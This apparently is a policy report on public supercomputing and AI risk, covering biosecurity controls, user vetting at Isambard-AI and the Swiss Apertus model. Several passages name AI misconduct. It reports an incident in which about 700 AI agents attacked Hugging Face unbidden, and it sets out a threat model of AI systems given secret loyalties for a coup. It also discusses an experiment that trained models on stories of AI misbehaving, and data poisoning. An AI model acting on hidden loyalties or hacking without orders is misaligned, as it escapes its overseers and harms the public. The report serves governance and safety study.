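A lack of laboratory skill is probably the main thing stopping most people from making a biological weapon. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study of 153 novices in which access to mid-2025 language models did not significantly improve their ability to complete laboratory tasks, although those with access made modestly more progress on some steps. In a different study, of work done entirely on a computer, novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet. AI seems to help much more with the digital part of the work than with the physical part.

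This evidence is indirect, because both studies tested general-purpose language models instead of genome models. It may also soon be out of date. Chan and colleagues cite researchers who think such studies exaggerate the importance of hands-on experience, and laboratory robots could take over some of the physical work. Still, by the time of their review, no published study had shown AI designing a new human pathogen that worked in a laboratory. An earlier and more sceptical review, *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), concluded that existing models posed no immediate risk and that much of the research was speculative. Its conclusion about risk applies only to the models available in 2024, and developers have since released far more capable ones.

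A trained biologist with a laboratory would gain more from a genome model than a novice would, because the biologist can interpret its output and test it. Most scientists who apply for supercomputer time for biological projects fit this description, so the need for laboratory skill protects less against a dishonest recipient than against the general public. Such recipients are presumably rare, as in other fields.

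For someone who already has the skill, data may be a bigger obstacle than compute. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) argues that controls on data may be among the most effective measures left once chips and code are widely available. Evo 2 supports this argument, since leaving certain genomes out of its training data made it worse at certain tasks despite its very large training run. So does GenSLMs, whose developers used little compute but relied on millions of sequences that other scientists had collected and published.

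Compute looks like the weakest of the three barriers for small, specialised models. Zakaria observes that people can develop many biological tools with modest compute and open data, so controls designed for large language models, such as export restrictions on chips, may not work. Compute is a serious barrier for a model as large as Evo 2, but publishing the parameters removes it for everyone else. The most important decisions about a large public allocation are therefore which data the team may train on and what it may release.

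### Managed access

Some biosecurity experts want developers of hazardous models to choose their users instead of publishing everything. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), a report for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, proposes four levels of risk. Anyone could download a tool at the lowest level. At the other three, users would have to show that they were legitimate, with stricter checks at higher levels.

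They would allow lighter checks for structured access through an online interface, because the developer can see what users ask for and withdraw a tool that proves more dangerous than expected. Some companies already work this way. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3 online but gives the parameters only to users with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation.

Rivera objects that academic groups, which develop many of these tools, cannot afford such arrangements. A rough calculation supports this. A 25-billion-parameter model, like the largest of the GenSLMs, fits on one H100. Keeping that chip available all year would cost about $17,500 to $31,000 and take 8,760 hours, about eight times the 1,100 hours for training all the general models. Someone would also have to build the interface, maintain it after the research grant ended, and decide which strangers to trust.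 A group could save money by switching the chip on only when a user needed it, but it would still need the same staff time.

Managed access also hinders research. Researchers often need a model's parameters to adapt it to their own problems. When Google DeepMind at first withheld AlphaFold 3's code, other scientists complained that even the published article's reviewers could not examine it properly. Such restrictions can lead outsiders to build an open copy, as happened with AlphaFold 2. The restriction then wastes effort and controls the capability only briefly.

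Rivera concludes that managed access is not appropriate for current biological tools, partly because experts have not agreed on which capabilities are dangerous. Carter and Butchello think developers can start managing access now and refine the risk levels later. Rivera is right about most tools, as the RAND index suggests, since half of even the advanced ones needed no immediate action. But the argument is much less convincing for the 13 tools rated Red. Publication is irreversible, so the lack of an agreed definition of danger is a poor reason to publish all of them.

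The two sides largely agree on who should pay. Carter and Butchello ask funders to provide free or cheap hosting to developers who manage access properly. Rivera wants the Department of Energy, which runs the US national laboratories, to build facilities where developers can host high-risk models for approved users. The laboratories have the computers and experience protecting classified research. Hosting one GenSLMs-sized model for a year would take little of their chip time, less than 2% of the Aurora allocation.

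Shared compute would then reduce the risk, because developers would accept restrictions in return for something they need. Free hosting might well attract a small group that wants to be careful but lacks the money. It would not attract a company that wants to keep its model to itself, or a scientist who believes in publishing everything.

### Controls on data

A funder could also restrict the data that models learn from. Bloomfield and colleagues sort biological data into five levels by how much each kind would help an AI system acquire dangerous abilities. The vast majority of data falls into the lowest level, which would have no restrictions. For the most sensitive data, scientists would send their code to a secure computer that holds the data and receive only results that had passed a check. Models trained on the most hazardous data would also stay on that computer.

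Health researchers already work like this with patient records. The All of Us programme, run by the US National Institutes of Health, keeps the burden reasonable. A scientist's university accepts responsibility for its users, and the scientist takes a course, passes an exam and signs a code of conduct. The scientist then describes each new project without having to reapply for access. Rivera, who doubts the value of managed access for most models, recommends this approach for sensitive data and wants a secure branch of NAIRR to copy it.

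Training a large model inside such an environment may require a special cluster. Few universities could afford one, so public compute programs could provide this too. Scientists required to work there would presumably object less if the computing time were free.

Data controls have three main weaknesses. First, they cannot withdraw data that are already public, which is why Bloomfield and colleagues concentrate on newly created data. Second, nobody has established which data matter most. The proposed levels assume that records of what a virus does are more dangerous than its genetic sequence alone, but some models make useful predictions from sequences alone, and Bloomfield and colleagues accept that they might have to revise the levels. Third, the controls don't reach every developer. *The time window before biological AI spreads* points out that private or state-held datasets may give a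 model abilities that outsiders cannot easily assess.

The controls could also obstruct the work that public agencies most want to support. GenSLMs depended on scientists sharing coronavirus genomes quickly and openly during a pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the controls on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, which seems essential. But a team preparing its models before an outbreak would still face the controls.

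RAND gave governments similar advice in August 2026, when it published nine measures against biological attacks that use AI. These include protecting biological tools and datasets and making the materials for a weapon harder to obtain, according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026). Rivera similarly wants companies that make DNA to order to screen those orders, and to update their screening for sequences designed by AI. Screening has an advantage over every condition on compute because it applies equally whether someone used a national supercomputer, rented a few chips or downloaded a finished model.

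### Review before an allocation

Adding questions about misuse to proposal reviews, as NSF could do for NAIRR, would also be the easiest safeguard for the national laboratories, because academic groups already write proposals. Reviewers could ask what data the team will use, whether the model might help someone make a pathogen more harmful, and whether the team plans to publish the parameters. For GenSLMs, the answer to the last question would have deserved some discussion, though reviewers might still have approved publication because repeating the work would take so little compute.

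It is unclear what review the national laboratories now require. Neither Zvyagin and colleagues nor insideHPC mentions a check for misuse on the GenSLMs allocations, though one may have taken place. In September 2025, Rivera recommended that the White House science office define a narrow class of computer-based pathogen research that would need additional review before funding and again before release. This suggests that no adequate federal rule existed then, though individual laboratories may have had their own procedures. The Department of Energy could clear this up by publishing the criteria its laboratories use.

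Rivera's narrow definition would work better than a compute threshold because it would cover a 43-hour training run on hazardous data but exclude a million-hour run on wheat. It would be hard to write, though. If it were vague, every virologist would need review by the same few biosecurity specialists, and the delays would be worst when an outbreak made the research urgent. A laboratory could limit the burden by having ordinary reviewers refer to the specialists only projects that train or adapt models on restricted classes of pathogen data.

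Refusing a request would often achieve little by itself, since a team that needs a thousand H100-hours can get them elsewhere. Approving the request with conditions would achieve more. A laboratory could grant the time, supply sensitive data inside a secure environment, and host the finished model for approved users. A team that wanted hundreds of thousands of hours would have good reason to accept those terms, because it would have trouble finding that much compute elsewhere.

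## Isambard-AI: vetting users and watching workloads on a public cluster

Conditions on a grant of computing time work only if someone checks that recipients follow them. Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol, shows how much checking a public operator does. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each about as fast as an H100, and belongs to the AI Research Resource (AIRR), Britain's counterpart to NAIRR. Running all the chips for a year would provide about 6.7 × 10^25 FLOP, enough to train GPT-4 three times. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the government's research funder, chooses most of the projects, and the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing (BriCS) runs the machine.

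### A project that trained a badly behaved model on purpose

One of the projects came from Geodesic Research, a small safety group in Cambridge. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models misbehave partly because their training data contains so much text about AI misbehaving. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens, and varied only the text about AI. They removed most of that text for one model. For two others, they added invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a temptation and either gave in or resisted.

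They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of which served the AI at people's expense. The table shows how often each model chose that action. The invented documents covered the situations in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

| Training text | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
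| Extra stories of AI misbehaving | 51% | 40% |
| Extra stories of AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples made much more difference than the bad ones, and much of their effect remained after the models were trained as assistants. A multiple-choice answer is weak evidence of what a model would do with real tools and a long task, and these models are too small to test that way. Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the runs and see how much the results vary by chance. The models trained on good examples scored two to four percentage points lower on average across seven capability tests.

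By the usual formula, each model needed

6 × (6.9 × 10^9) × (5.5 × 10^11) ≈ 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP,

or 16,000 H100-hours at 40% of peak speed. The actual figure was about 20,000. That would take four A100s about 20 months, so this is the kind of controlled training experiment that academics usually give up on. It is also safety research that a company could use cheaply. Adding the good examples in a final billion tokens of training, which takes only about 30 H100-hours, worked nearly as well as including them from the start.

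### Who gets in

Geodesic said in an application on Manifund, a charitable grants website, that the UK's AI Security Institute had given it H100 time worth about $500,000. That is roughly 90,000 hours at the 2024 price, enough for three full runs and some smaller ones. The fourth model reused an earlier group's training. The University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* lists the project as joint work with the institute, so the institute probably chose the project itself, without an open competition.

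Anyone else with the same plan would have to apply to UKRI through one of the three routes listed in BriCS's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*. Gateway grants provide up to 10,000 GPU-hours. Rapid Access, for small and medium-sized companies, provides up to 20,000. AI Open Access provides between 50,000 and 1.4 million. Three runs like Geodesic's would need AI Open Access.

Checks on identity are fairly strict. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, which gives the October 2026 rules for Gateway grants, requires a project's leader to be under contract with an eligible organisation for longer than the project lasts. Every team member needs an official email address that identifies them by name, so Gmail addresses are not allowed. Most users then log in through their university's own system. An impostor would therefore have to pass an employer's checks as well as UKRI's. But once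 the project begins, only the leader can add people, and BriCS tells leaders that they may invite anyone within the limits of their responsibilities.

The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* explains that companies backed by Sovereign AI, a £500 million government programme, get dedicated access to Isambard-AI through a separate route.

### Who reviews the science

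One staff member gives each Gateway application what UKRI calls a light-touch review. The reviewer asks whether the use of AI is new, what the project will produce and whether it supports government priorities. If there are too many good applications for the available chips, UKRI chooses among them partly at random. Under UKRI's November 2025 guidance, the reviewer also had to consider whether anyone had raised concerns about the applicant's compliance information. The current criteria omit this check, though applicants still submit the information.

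Large grants get closer attention from less obvious judges. Under UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, the applicants review each other, with up to five applications each. Separate pools prevent them from improving their own chances by marking down a rival. One of the four criteria is how the team will handle ethics and responsible research, which is the natural place to ask about misuse. But the applicants work on anything from nuclear fusion to medicine, and a fusion physicist is badly placed to judge whether a model of viruses is dangerous. Engineering biology is one of the priority subjects, and the biggest grant would provide

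(1.4 × 10^6) × (1.4 × 10^18) ≈ 2 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is close to what Evo 2 took.

### What users agree to

Once UKRI approves a project, software sets up the accounts in seconds, according to the University of Bristol's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack*. Each person must accept BriCS's *Access Terms*, a contract between the user's institution and the university, before using an account.

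The contract puts most of the legal risk on the user. The user's side is wholly responsible for complying with British and American export controls and the National Security and Investment Act, and guarantees that its answers to any background checks were true. If a third party sues over what the user did, the user's institution must cover the university's costs. A project's leader is legally responsible for the project, according to workshop slides from ExCALIBUR (2024), a British supercomputing programme.

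BriCS's *Acceptable Use Policy* bans spam, most cryptocurrency mining, anything illegal and any work outside the project that UKRI approved. The contract prohibits using the machine for terrorism. Neither document has a rule on training hazardous AI models, so nothing specific in them would stop a team from training a model to predict which mutations make a virus spread faster, if its application had described that work.

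UKRI's funding conditions for the machine include an ethics clause. Under BriCS's *Schedule 1*, UKRI and the university share responsibility for bringing ethical issues in "the Project" to the right regulator. But that term covers buying and running the supercomputer and expressly excludes the research that people do on it. The schedule also lists AI safety research among the machine's purposes, but does not reserve any share of the time for it.

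The rules at other public supercomputers differ in detail. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which buys supercomputers with the European Union and its member states, decides eligibility largely by where applicants are based. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, which runs Frontier for the US Department of Energy, restricts subject matter more than Bristol does, forbidding users to process information on the design or development of nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. However, it relies on users to classify their own information correctly, and a model built for vaccine research would not obviously fall under the ban even if it could help someone make a weapon. Neither body appears to have a public rule specifically on training hazardous AI models.

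### What the scheduler limits

No job on Isambard-AI's main queue may run for more than 24 hours. BriCS's *Job scheduling* explains that this shares the machine fairly, leaves time for security updates and reduces the work lost if something breaks. As on the Center for AI Safety's cluster, a user can save a run's progress and continue in another job. One of Geodesic's runs on 256 chips would take

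20,000 ÷ 256 ≈ 78 hours,

or four jobs.

The project's budget of hours is the firmer limit. According to BriCS, Isambard-AI's software will not start a job if the project has too few hours left to cover it. A team with a Gateway grant therefore cannot quietly train a model that needs 70,000 hours. The team can apply once for 50% more hours, but UKRI would know about the request.

BriCS's *Resource Management Model* allows any technically sound request within the budget. Administrators may cancel jobs to protect the health of the service. Nobody has to approve the purpose of each job, and requiring approval would be impractical on a machine where people experiment all day.

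### What the logs can show

Under its *Data Privacy Policy*, BriCS collects users' names, employers, project descriptions and internet addresses, along with how much computing each person used and traces of what they did on the system. It keeps project and accounting records until two years after the service closes, and other system logs for up to five years. It may use the records to detect crime and enforce its policies.

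This system seems to have been designed mainly to stop intruders. Slides from an April 2024 workshop hosted by STFC (2024), a British research council, describe plans to send logs to a separate security centre that could trigger the university's network "kill switch". The stated aims were to limit the damage from an incident and keep a reliable record of events. Such a record would help an investigator find out who had used a stolen account, but not whether an authorised project was dangerous.

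An operator can still learn a fair amount without reading anyone's code. The number of chips and the length of a job set a ceiling on the arithmetic. For 256 chips running for a day, the ceiling is

256 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 86,400 ≈ 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP.

Adding up a project's jobs gives an upper limit on the computing it used. Power use shows whether the chips were busy. Network traffic helps distinguish one large training run, in which the chips exchange results at every step, from hundreds of small, unrelated experiments.

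Researchers have tried to identify programs from such signals. Bogdan Copos and Sean Peisert (2020) measured the electricity used by a rack of computers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory while it ran standard scientific programs. Their method recognised particular programs with precision and recall of up to 95%. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of target programs that raise an alarm. In 2022, researchers at MIT released a collection of labelled jobs from a working university cluster so that others could test methods on real neural networks. The labels record the type of network, such as an image classifier or a language model, so an operator could not learn what a network was for even from a method that got every label right.

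Even an accurate classifier can raise mostly false alarms when hazardous jobs are rare. Suppose a cluster runs 100,000 jobs a year, ten of them hazardous, and a classifier catches 95% of the hazardous jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would raise about 1,000 false alarms and nine or ten true ones, so staff who followed up on them would be questioning someone who had done nothing wrong more than 99% of the time. The example is optimistic, since nobody has shown that a classifier can recognise hazardous research at all.

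Geodesic's models show why it would be so hard to detect harmful training by watching workloads. One model was trained on extra good examples and another on extra bad examples, but both had the same design and size and processed almost the same amount of text. Their chip counts, run length, power use and network traffic would have been practically identical. To tell them apart, an operator would have had to look at the 1% of the data that differed or test the finished models.

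BriCS can ask for that information, since users must provide details of their data and software on reasonable request so that staff can check compliance. It can also suspend access if a team appears to be breaking the terms. But staff need a reason to ask, and they seldom find one in ordinary logs. Monitoring also ends when the results leave the machine. Monitoring works best for catching stolen accounts, cryptocurrency mining and jobs far larger than a project's description suggests.

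### Releasing the results

Isambard-AI users, like NAIRR users, must share their useful results with the public. Geodesic published its models, including those trained on stories of misbehaving AI, along with the invented documents and the tests. UKRI's published rules do not require anyone to review a model before release.

Releasing the models was probably the right decision. Tice and colleagues argue that the bad examples had only a modest effect, and that someone who wanted a misaligned model could make one more simply. The models are also far less capable than others that people can already download. Researchers can use the set to study how different training text changes the same model, which they could not do from the paper alone. But the group judged its own work, and a team with a more dangerous model would be free to do the same.

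### Why a size limit misses small models

Reviewing only the largest runs is attractive because size is the only thing an operator can measure reliably. This works fairly well for general-purpose models, which need large numbers of parameters and tokens to learn many subjects and skills.

A specialised model learns only one kind of pattern from one kind of data, so it can be dangerous without being large. A Gateway grant would provide enough computing time to train all the general GenSLMs models nine times, or the protein-design model RFdiffusion more than 60 times. If UKRI reviewed safety only for projects using at least 50,000 hours, it would examine Geodesic's language models, which can do little harm, but miss GenSLMs and RFdiffusion. Lowering the threshold to 150 hours would mean reviewing nearly everybody.

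### Checking customers in the cloud

Someone turned away from Isambard-AI can rent chips from a commercial provider, so some researchers want those providers to run checks too. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim, Fist and colleagues compared cloud companies to banks, which must verify who their customers are and report suspicious transactions. Under their proposal, a provider would verify customers who use large amounts of compute, keep records and tell the government about the largest training runs. They argued that providers could do most of this without reading customers' code or data, because the information they already collect for billing and maintenance shows roughly what type of job a customer is running and how much compute it uses.

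Governments have adopted little of it. President Biden's 2023 executive order told the Department of Commerce to require American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. In January 2024, Commerce proposed a rule that would also have made the companies verify foreign customers' identities, but it had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked the order a year later. The government kept its authority to require the identity checks, because that authority also came from an order Trump had signed in 2021. In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made operators of large clusters check customers who bought enough compute to train a frontier model.

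The proposal would have been more useful against a foreign company training a frontier model than against a small group with a biological one, because it depended on size. The operators of a public cluster already know more about their users than a cloud company would have learned under the proposal. UKRI has a written description of every project before it starts, and it can easily ask further questions.

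### A scheme with three levels

UKRI could build a better system from the routes it already has.

| Project | Check | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20,000 GPU-hours | Identity, short description, a yes-or-no question about hazardous subjects | UKRI staff |
| 50,000 GPU-hours or more | The same, plus scientific review and a plan for releasing any model | Other researchers and UKRI staff |
| Hazardous subject, any size | The same, plus review of the data, the users and the release | Specialists in that subject |

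The list of hazardous subjects would have to be short and specific. It might include training a model on data about dangerous pathogens and training one to break into computer systems. A false answer would breach the contract and give BriCS grounds to close the account. Staff should also read the project descriptions, because an honest applicant may not realise that a project involves a listed subject.

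Geodesic's project would fall under the second level. Reviewers might have asked why the group needed to publish the misaligned models, and it had a reasonable answer. Specialists would review a 1,000-hour model of how viruses infect human cells, which one member of staff could approve under the present rules.

Suppose UKRI received 1,000 applications a year, 100 of them large, and 30 of the total touched a hazardous subject. Assume also that a small application takes 15 minutes to check, a large one takes 15 hours of reviewers' time and a specialist review takes 20 hours on top. The first two levels would take

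(900 × 0.25) + (100 × 15) = 1,725 hours,

and the specialist reviews another 600. Sending every application to specialists would take 20,000. These numbers are invented, but the scheme would stay affordable as long as few projects needed the third level.

People who run computing for medical research already divide such checks between organisations. In the Alan Turing Institute's *Shared Responsibility Model*, for a system called FRIDGE, the body that allocates computing time judges whether a project is suitable, and the organisation that runs the secure research environment approves the researchers and manages the data. UKRI could use the same division for the third level. It would also have to stop leaders of these projects from adding users without approval and require them to report any significant change of plan.

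### What the checks cost researchers

Delay matters more in AI than in most sciences. Gil and Jha (2024), in *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research*, a report on a workshop for the US National Science Foundation, describe a field that works to frequent conference deadlines. The projects that need the most compute are also exploratory, so researchers struggle to plan them in advance. UKRI aims to give successful Gateway applicants access within a month. An extra month for specialist review could make a student miss a conference, and a strict ban on changing direction would do more harm. Project leaders should be able to change direction freely within a subject and need permission only to enter one on the list.

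Closer monitoring would also expose unpublished ideas. BriCS already passes some information about users and their computing to funders and employers. Routine inspection of code and data would add much more to that information, and might deter researchers who study their own funders or employers. It would also give more people access to valuable models, which they might leak. Inspection is easier to justify for the third level, or after a specific warning.

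A vague list would threaten academic freedom. Officials could use a phrase like "research harmful to the public" to refuse work that merely embarrassed the government, and cautious scientists might avoid whole subjects. UKRI could reduce this risk by publishing the list, giving reasons for refusals and letting applicants appeal to someone who did not make the first decision.

Nationality is the hardest of these problems because the law already treats some users differently based on it. BriCS warns that special regulations control the use of its machines by citizens of certain countries, and cites British sanctions and American export controls. UKRI's general conditions for research grants also require clearance, where it applies, under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which vets some foreign researchers in sensitive subjects. Governments reasonably worry that other states will recruit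 or pressure scientists abroad. But nationality is weak evidence of whether a particular person is dangerous. British citizens can misuse models too, and universities would lose many of the people who do safety research if they excluded foreign students.

UKRI has to obey those laws, but it should not add to them. For a hazardous project, specialists could vet every user the same way, regardless of nationality, and ask what each person needs to see. For the great majority of projects, a verified employer and a sensible description are enough. The extra review would apply to perhaps a few dozen teams a year and would cover their data and release plans, which reviewers cannot determine from Isambard-AI's logs.

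## Apertus on the Alps supercomputer: public computing as a check on concentrated power

Checks like UKRI's guard against misuse by people who receive public compute. Many supporters of public compute worry more about the few companies that already have the most computing power, and the governments that can give those companies orders. They argue that a country with its own chips and models is harder to exploit or cut off.

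Switzerland is a good place to test this argument. In September 2025 ETH Zurich, EPFL (the federal technical university in Lausanne) and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released Apertus, a general-purpose language model they had trained on Alps, a public supercomputer in Lugano.

### A fully open model

*Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes two versions of the Apertus language model, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The developers trained both on 15 trillion tokens of text in 1,811 languages, about 40% of it not in English. They used only openly available data and removed text from websites whose owners had barred AI crawlers by January 2025, even from copies that others had collected before the owners objected. They also left some tokens out of the training objective so that the model would not memorise passages word for word.

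Developers of open-weight models usually publish the parameters and little else. The Apertus team also published the training code, the scripts for rebuilding the data and many intermediate versions of the model. The training text includes synthetic documents for research on data poisoning, the practice of slipping text into a model's training data to give it a hidden behaviour. Outsiders seldom know exactly what a large model was trained on, so Apertus is unusually useful for this kind of safety research.

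Apertus's performance is less impressive. The table gives percentage scores for the 70-billion-parameter assistant, OLMo 2 (a smaller fully open model from an American nonprofit), and open-weight models from Meta and Alibaba. Hernández-Cano and colleagues ran all the tests.

| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
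| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 30.8 | 44.3 | 60.3 | 67.8 |
| Short programs (MBPP) | 47.0 | 41.8 | 75.6 | 74.6 |
| Postgraduate science (GPQA) | 30.6 | 35.0 | 59.6 | 46.9 |
| Questions about Switzerland | 67.2 | 62.2 | 74.3 | 70.0 |
| Common sense in many languages | 55.3 | 53.0 | 53.8 | 51.5 |

Apertus did little better on GPQA than the roughly 25% expected from guessing, and Llama beat it even on questions about Switzerland. Llama 3.3 is the same size as Apertus, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text, so a shortage of compute for the main training run does not explain the gap. Part of the reason is that most of the rival models had gone through reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which the Apertus team had not yet tried. The strict data rules probably lowered performance too. In *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim,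 2026), Leslie Teo of AI Singapore, which has adapted Apertus for Southeast Asian languages, says that truly open developers have to do without some data and that performance suffers.

By September 2026, people had downloaded Apertus over four million times. Downloads are a weak measure of use, but Ibrahim reports that the project's community lead knew of at least 70 deployments and over a hundred derivative versions. The canton of Ticino is moving its automated translation of administrative documents to Apertus, partly because its migration office handles personal papers in several languages. Journalists at Bajour, a news site in Basel, use Apertus to search years of transcripts from the cantonal parliament, according to CSCS (2026).

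In July 2026 the developers released version 1.5, which can also interpret images and audio. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), they made it by training the original models further. The larger model was trained on another 2 trillion tokens, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026), so the update took about an eighth as much compute as the original training.

### How much Alps can train

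The usual formula gives

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

for the 70-billion-parameter model. Hernández-Cano and colleagues' own, more detailed estimate is 6.74 × 10^24, so the formula is about 7% too low. The main run took around 6 million GPU-hours on Nvidia GH200 chips. Dividing one figure by the other gives 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour, or 31% of peak speed, which is close to the 30% that Sastry and colleagues assumed.

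At specialist companies' September 2026 prices, 6 million H100-hours would cost $12 million to $21 million, which many governments and medium-sized companies could afford. But the run needed up to 4,096 chips at once, and Antena 3 reports that large cloud providers often prefer long contracts with the biggest AI developers. Owning the machine therefore gave the Swiss researchers more certainty than a rental budget would have.

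Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 comes to about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, over 70 times as much as Apertus. Alps has 10,752 GH200 chips. If every chip worked on AI for a year at 40% of peak speed, the machine would provide

10,752 × 8,760 × (1.4 × 10^18) ≈ 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

That would be enough for about 20 models like Apertus, or a quarter of one Grok 4. At the speed the Apertus team achieved, training Grok 4 would take over four and a half years. CSCS also has to support climate science, astrophysics, biology and other fields, so no AI project will get the whole machine.

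Apertus 2.0 is already training on thousands of chips and should appear in 2027. Project co-lead Imanol Schlag says it will be the largest model the team can train on its own infrastructure (Blick, *Apertus 2.0*). It should have between 500 and 700 billion parameters, of which only some will be active for each token (Assodigitale, *Apertus resta un modello di ricerca*, 2026, summarising a report in Linkiesta). The section of Alps used for the first Apertus has about 6,000 chips. Running all of them for half a year, at the speed of the first run, would provide about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, or a seventeenth of the compute used to train Grok 4.

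### When a supplier refuses service

Schlag argues that Switzerland should have its own model because it cannot count on access to foreign AI. Blick gives the example of June 2026, when Anthropic blocked access to Claude because of American export controls. A foreign government or company cannot block access to a model that Ticino runs on its own computers.

The same is true of any open-weight model once somebody has downloaded it, though, and Llama 3.3 or Qwen2.5 would do most jobs better than the first Apertus. But Swiss researchers could keep improving Apertus if Meta and Alibaba stopped publishing models. They also know what data it learned from, which matters if another model's supplier might be hostile.

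A fallback also needs chips, and each copy of the 70-billion-parameter model takes two. Public AI, a nonprofit, reports in *With love, from Switzerland* (2025) that it arranged over 115,000 GPU-hours on 20 clusters in at least five countries to host the first release. Spreading the model over several countries makes it hard for one government to switch off. But 115,000 GPU-hours would run only six copies for a year. In an emergency, Alps could run over 5,000 copies if CSCS paused other scientists' work.

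Cloud companies host Apertus too. Amazon and Microsoft might have to obey an American order to stop, but CSCS also lists Swiss providers such as Swisscom and Infomaniak. The weakest point is the chips, which all come from Nvidia. Alps would keep working if sales of new chips to Switzerland were banned, but CSCS could not easily replace the machine, and the fallback would lag further behind every year.

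Apertus is therefore a reasonable fallback for translating and summarising documents, but it would be a poor one for a company that depends on AI agents to write software. Damiano Binaghi of Artificialy, a Swiss firm that uses Apertus a lot, told Ibrahim that version 1.5 still trails other open-weight models at multi-step tasks.

### Competition and expertise

Apertus puts little competitive pressure on the leading companies, and Schlag says the project "is not about competing with frontier models". One of Binaghi's colleagues estimates that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. Liip, a Zurich agency that has tested both versions, had not used either for client work by September 2026, mainly because Apertus too often adds claims that its sources do not support.

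The companies also learn from millions of users, which a university project cannot. Proton, a Swiss firm known for encrypted email, lets users of its assistant choose Apertus and volunteer their feedback to the researchers, according to Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026). That should improve the model, but Proton has far fewer users than the largest American services.

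The gain in expertise is much clearer. Training on thousands of chips involves problems that are rare on small machines. The Apertus team traced erratic speeds to a fault in Nvidia's driver and to slow file storage, patched an operating system flaw that crashed whole machines, and found settings that kept 4,096 chips working at 80% of the efficiency of a small group. Dozens of people at Swiss universities, who work for neither an AI company nor a ministry, now know how to solve such problems.

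Such people can tell a parliament whether a company's account of its costs or safety tests is plausible, and a regulator could hire them. This is probably the most valuable check that Apertus provides, and it didn't require a model that anybody would choose over Claude. But the team has never trained or tested a frontier model, its members can leave for better-paid jobs, and expertise doesn't give them access to a company's systems. METR's investigators, for example, knew what they wanted to do with HPIM, but OpenAI had already shut the model down.

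### AI-enabled coups

Some supporters of widely held compute worry about a more extreme danger. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could let one person or a small group take control of a country, including an established democracy.

1. Nobody rules alone today. Even dictators need soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse to cooperate (*AI-enabled coups*, a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum).
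2. AI systems may come to surpass the best human experts at developing weapons, planning strategy and hacking. A leader could then do without many of the people who might refuse.
3. The leader could openly build these systems to obey one person. Somebody with access to the training process could also give them a secret loyalty, which would persist after a government or an army had started to rely on them.
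4. A few people may have exclusive access to the most capable systems.
5. Those few could therefore seize power without the cooperation that used to be necessary.

Compute matters most to the fourth step. Davidson pointed out on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the chips for a frontier model already cost hundreds of millions of dollars (*News You Can Use* (2025) reprints the exchange). The gap between projects could widen further if the leading project used its own AI to speed up its research. Davidson and colleagues treat concentration within a project as a separate problem, in which a chief executive or an official might keep the best systems from everyone else, perhaps citing security.

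The second step is the most speculative. Armies still depend on people, and replacing enough of those people would take a lot of machinery as well as software. The July attack on Hugging Face makes the step somewhat easier to believe, since about 700 agents joined in a hacking operation with no humans taking part. But nobody had ordered them to do it, so the attack is also a reason to doubt that such a workforce would keep obeying its owner.

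Apertus offers little protection against any of this. It does not affect what the head of a frontier company tells its systems to do, and cannot end exclusive access inside that company. It also has a seventieth of Grok 4's compute, which is too little to balance the power of a leading project. Apertus could help most with secret loyalties. People who look for hidden behaviours need to practise on models whose training data they know, and the documents about data poisoning provide some of that practice, but they would still need access to the frontier model they suspected.

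Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI companies share their most powerful capabilities with several independent groups, so that no small group has them alone. They also advise governments to avoid a single centralised AI project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. A parliament or a court could get this access through an ordinary interface, without owning any chips, but people attempting a coup might be able to cut it off. A copy of a strong model on a public machine outside their control would be a more dependable safeguard, provided that its operators could prevent theft of the parameters.

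### Could public machines catch up?

A bigger budget would help public projects, but the leading companies also benefit from cheaper computation (the performance effect again), and they keep spending more. Thomas Schulthess, who directs CSCS, has warned that Alps and JUPITER, the largest European public machine, are already reaching their limits. He wants Switzerland to work with other countries and to treat training data as a global public good, as climate scientists do with theirs (Blick's *Schweiz lanciert neue Apertus-Version im Frühling*).

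Some arithmetic shows how far that would go. JUPITER has about 24,000 GH200 chips, and Isambard-AI has 5,448. With Alps, the three machines could provide

40,200 × 8,760 × (1.4 × 10^18) ≈ 4.9 × 10^26 FLOP

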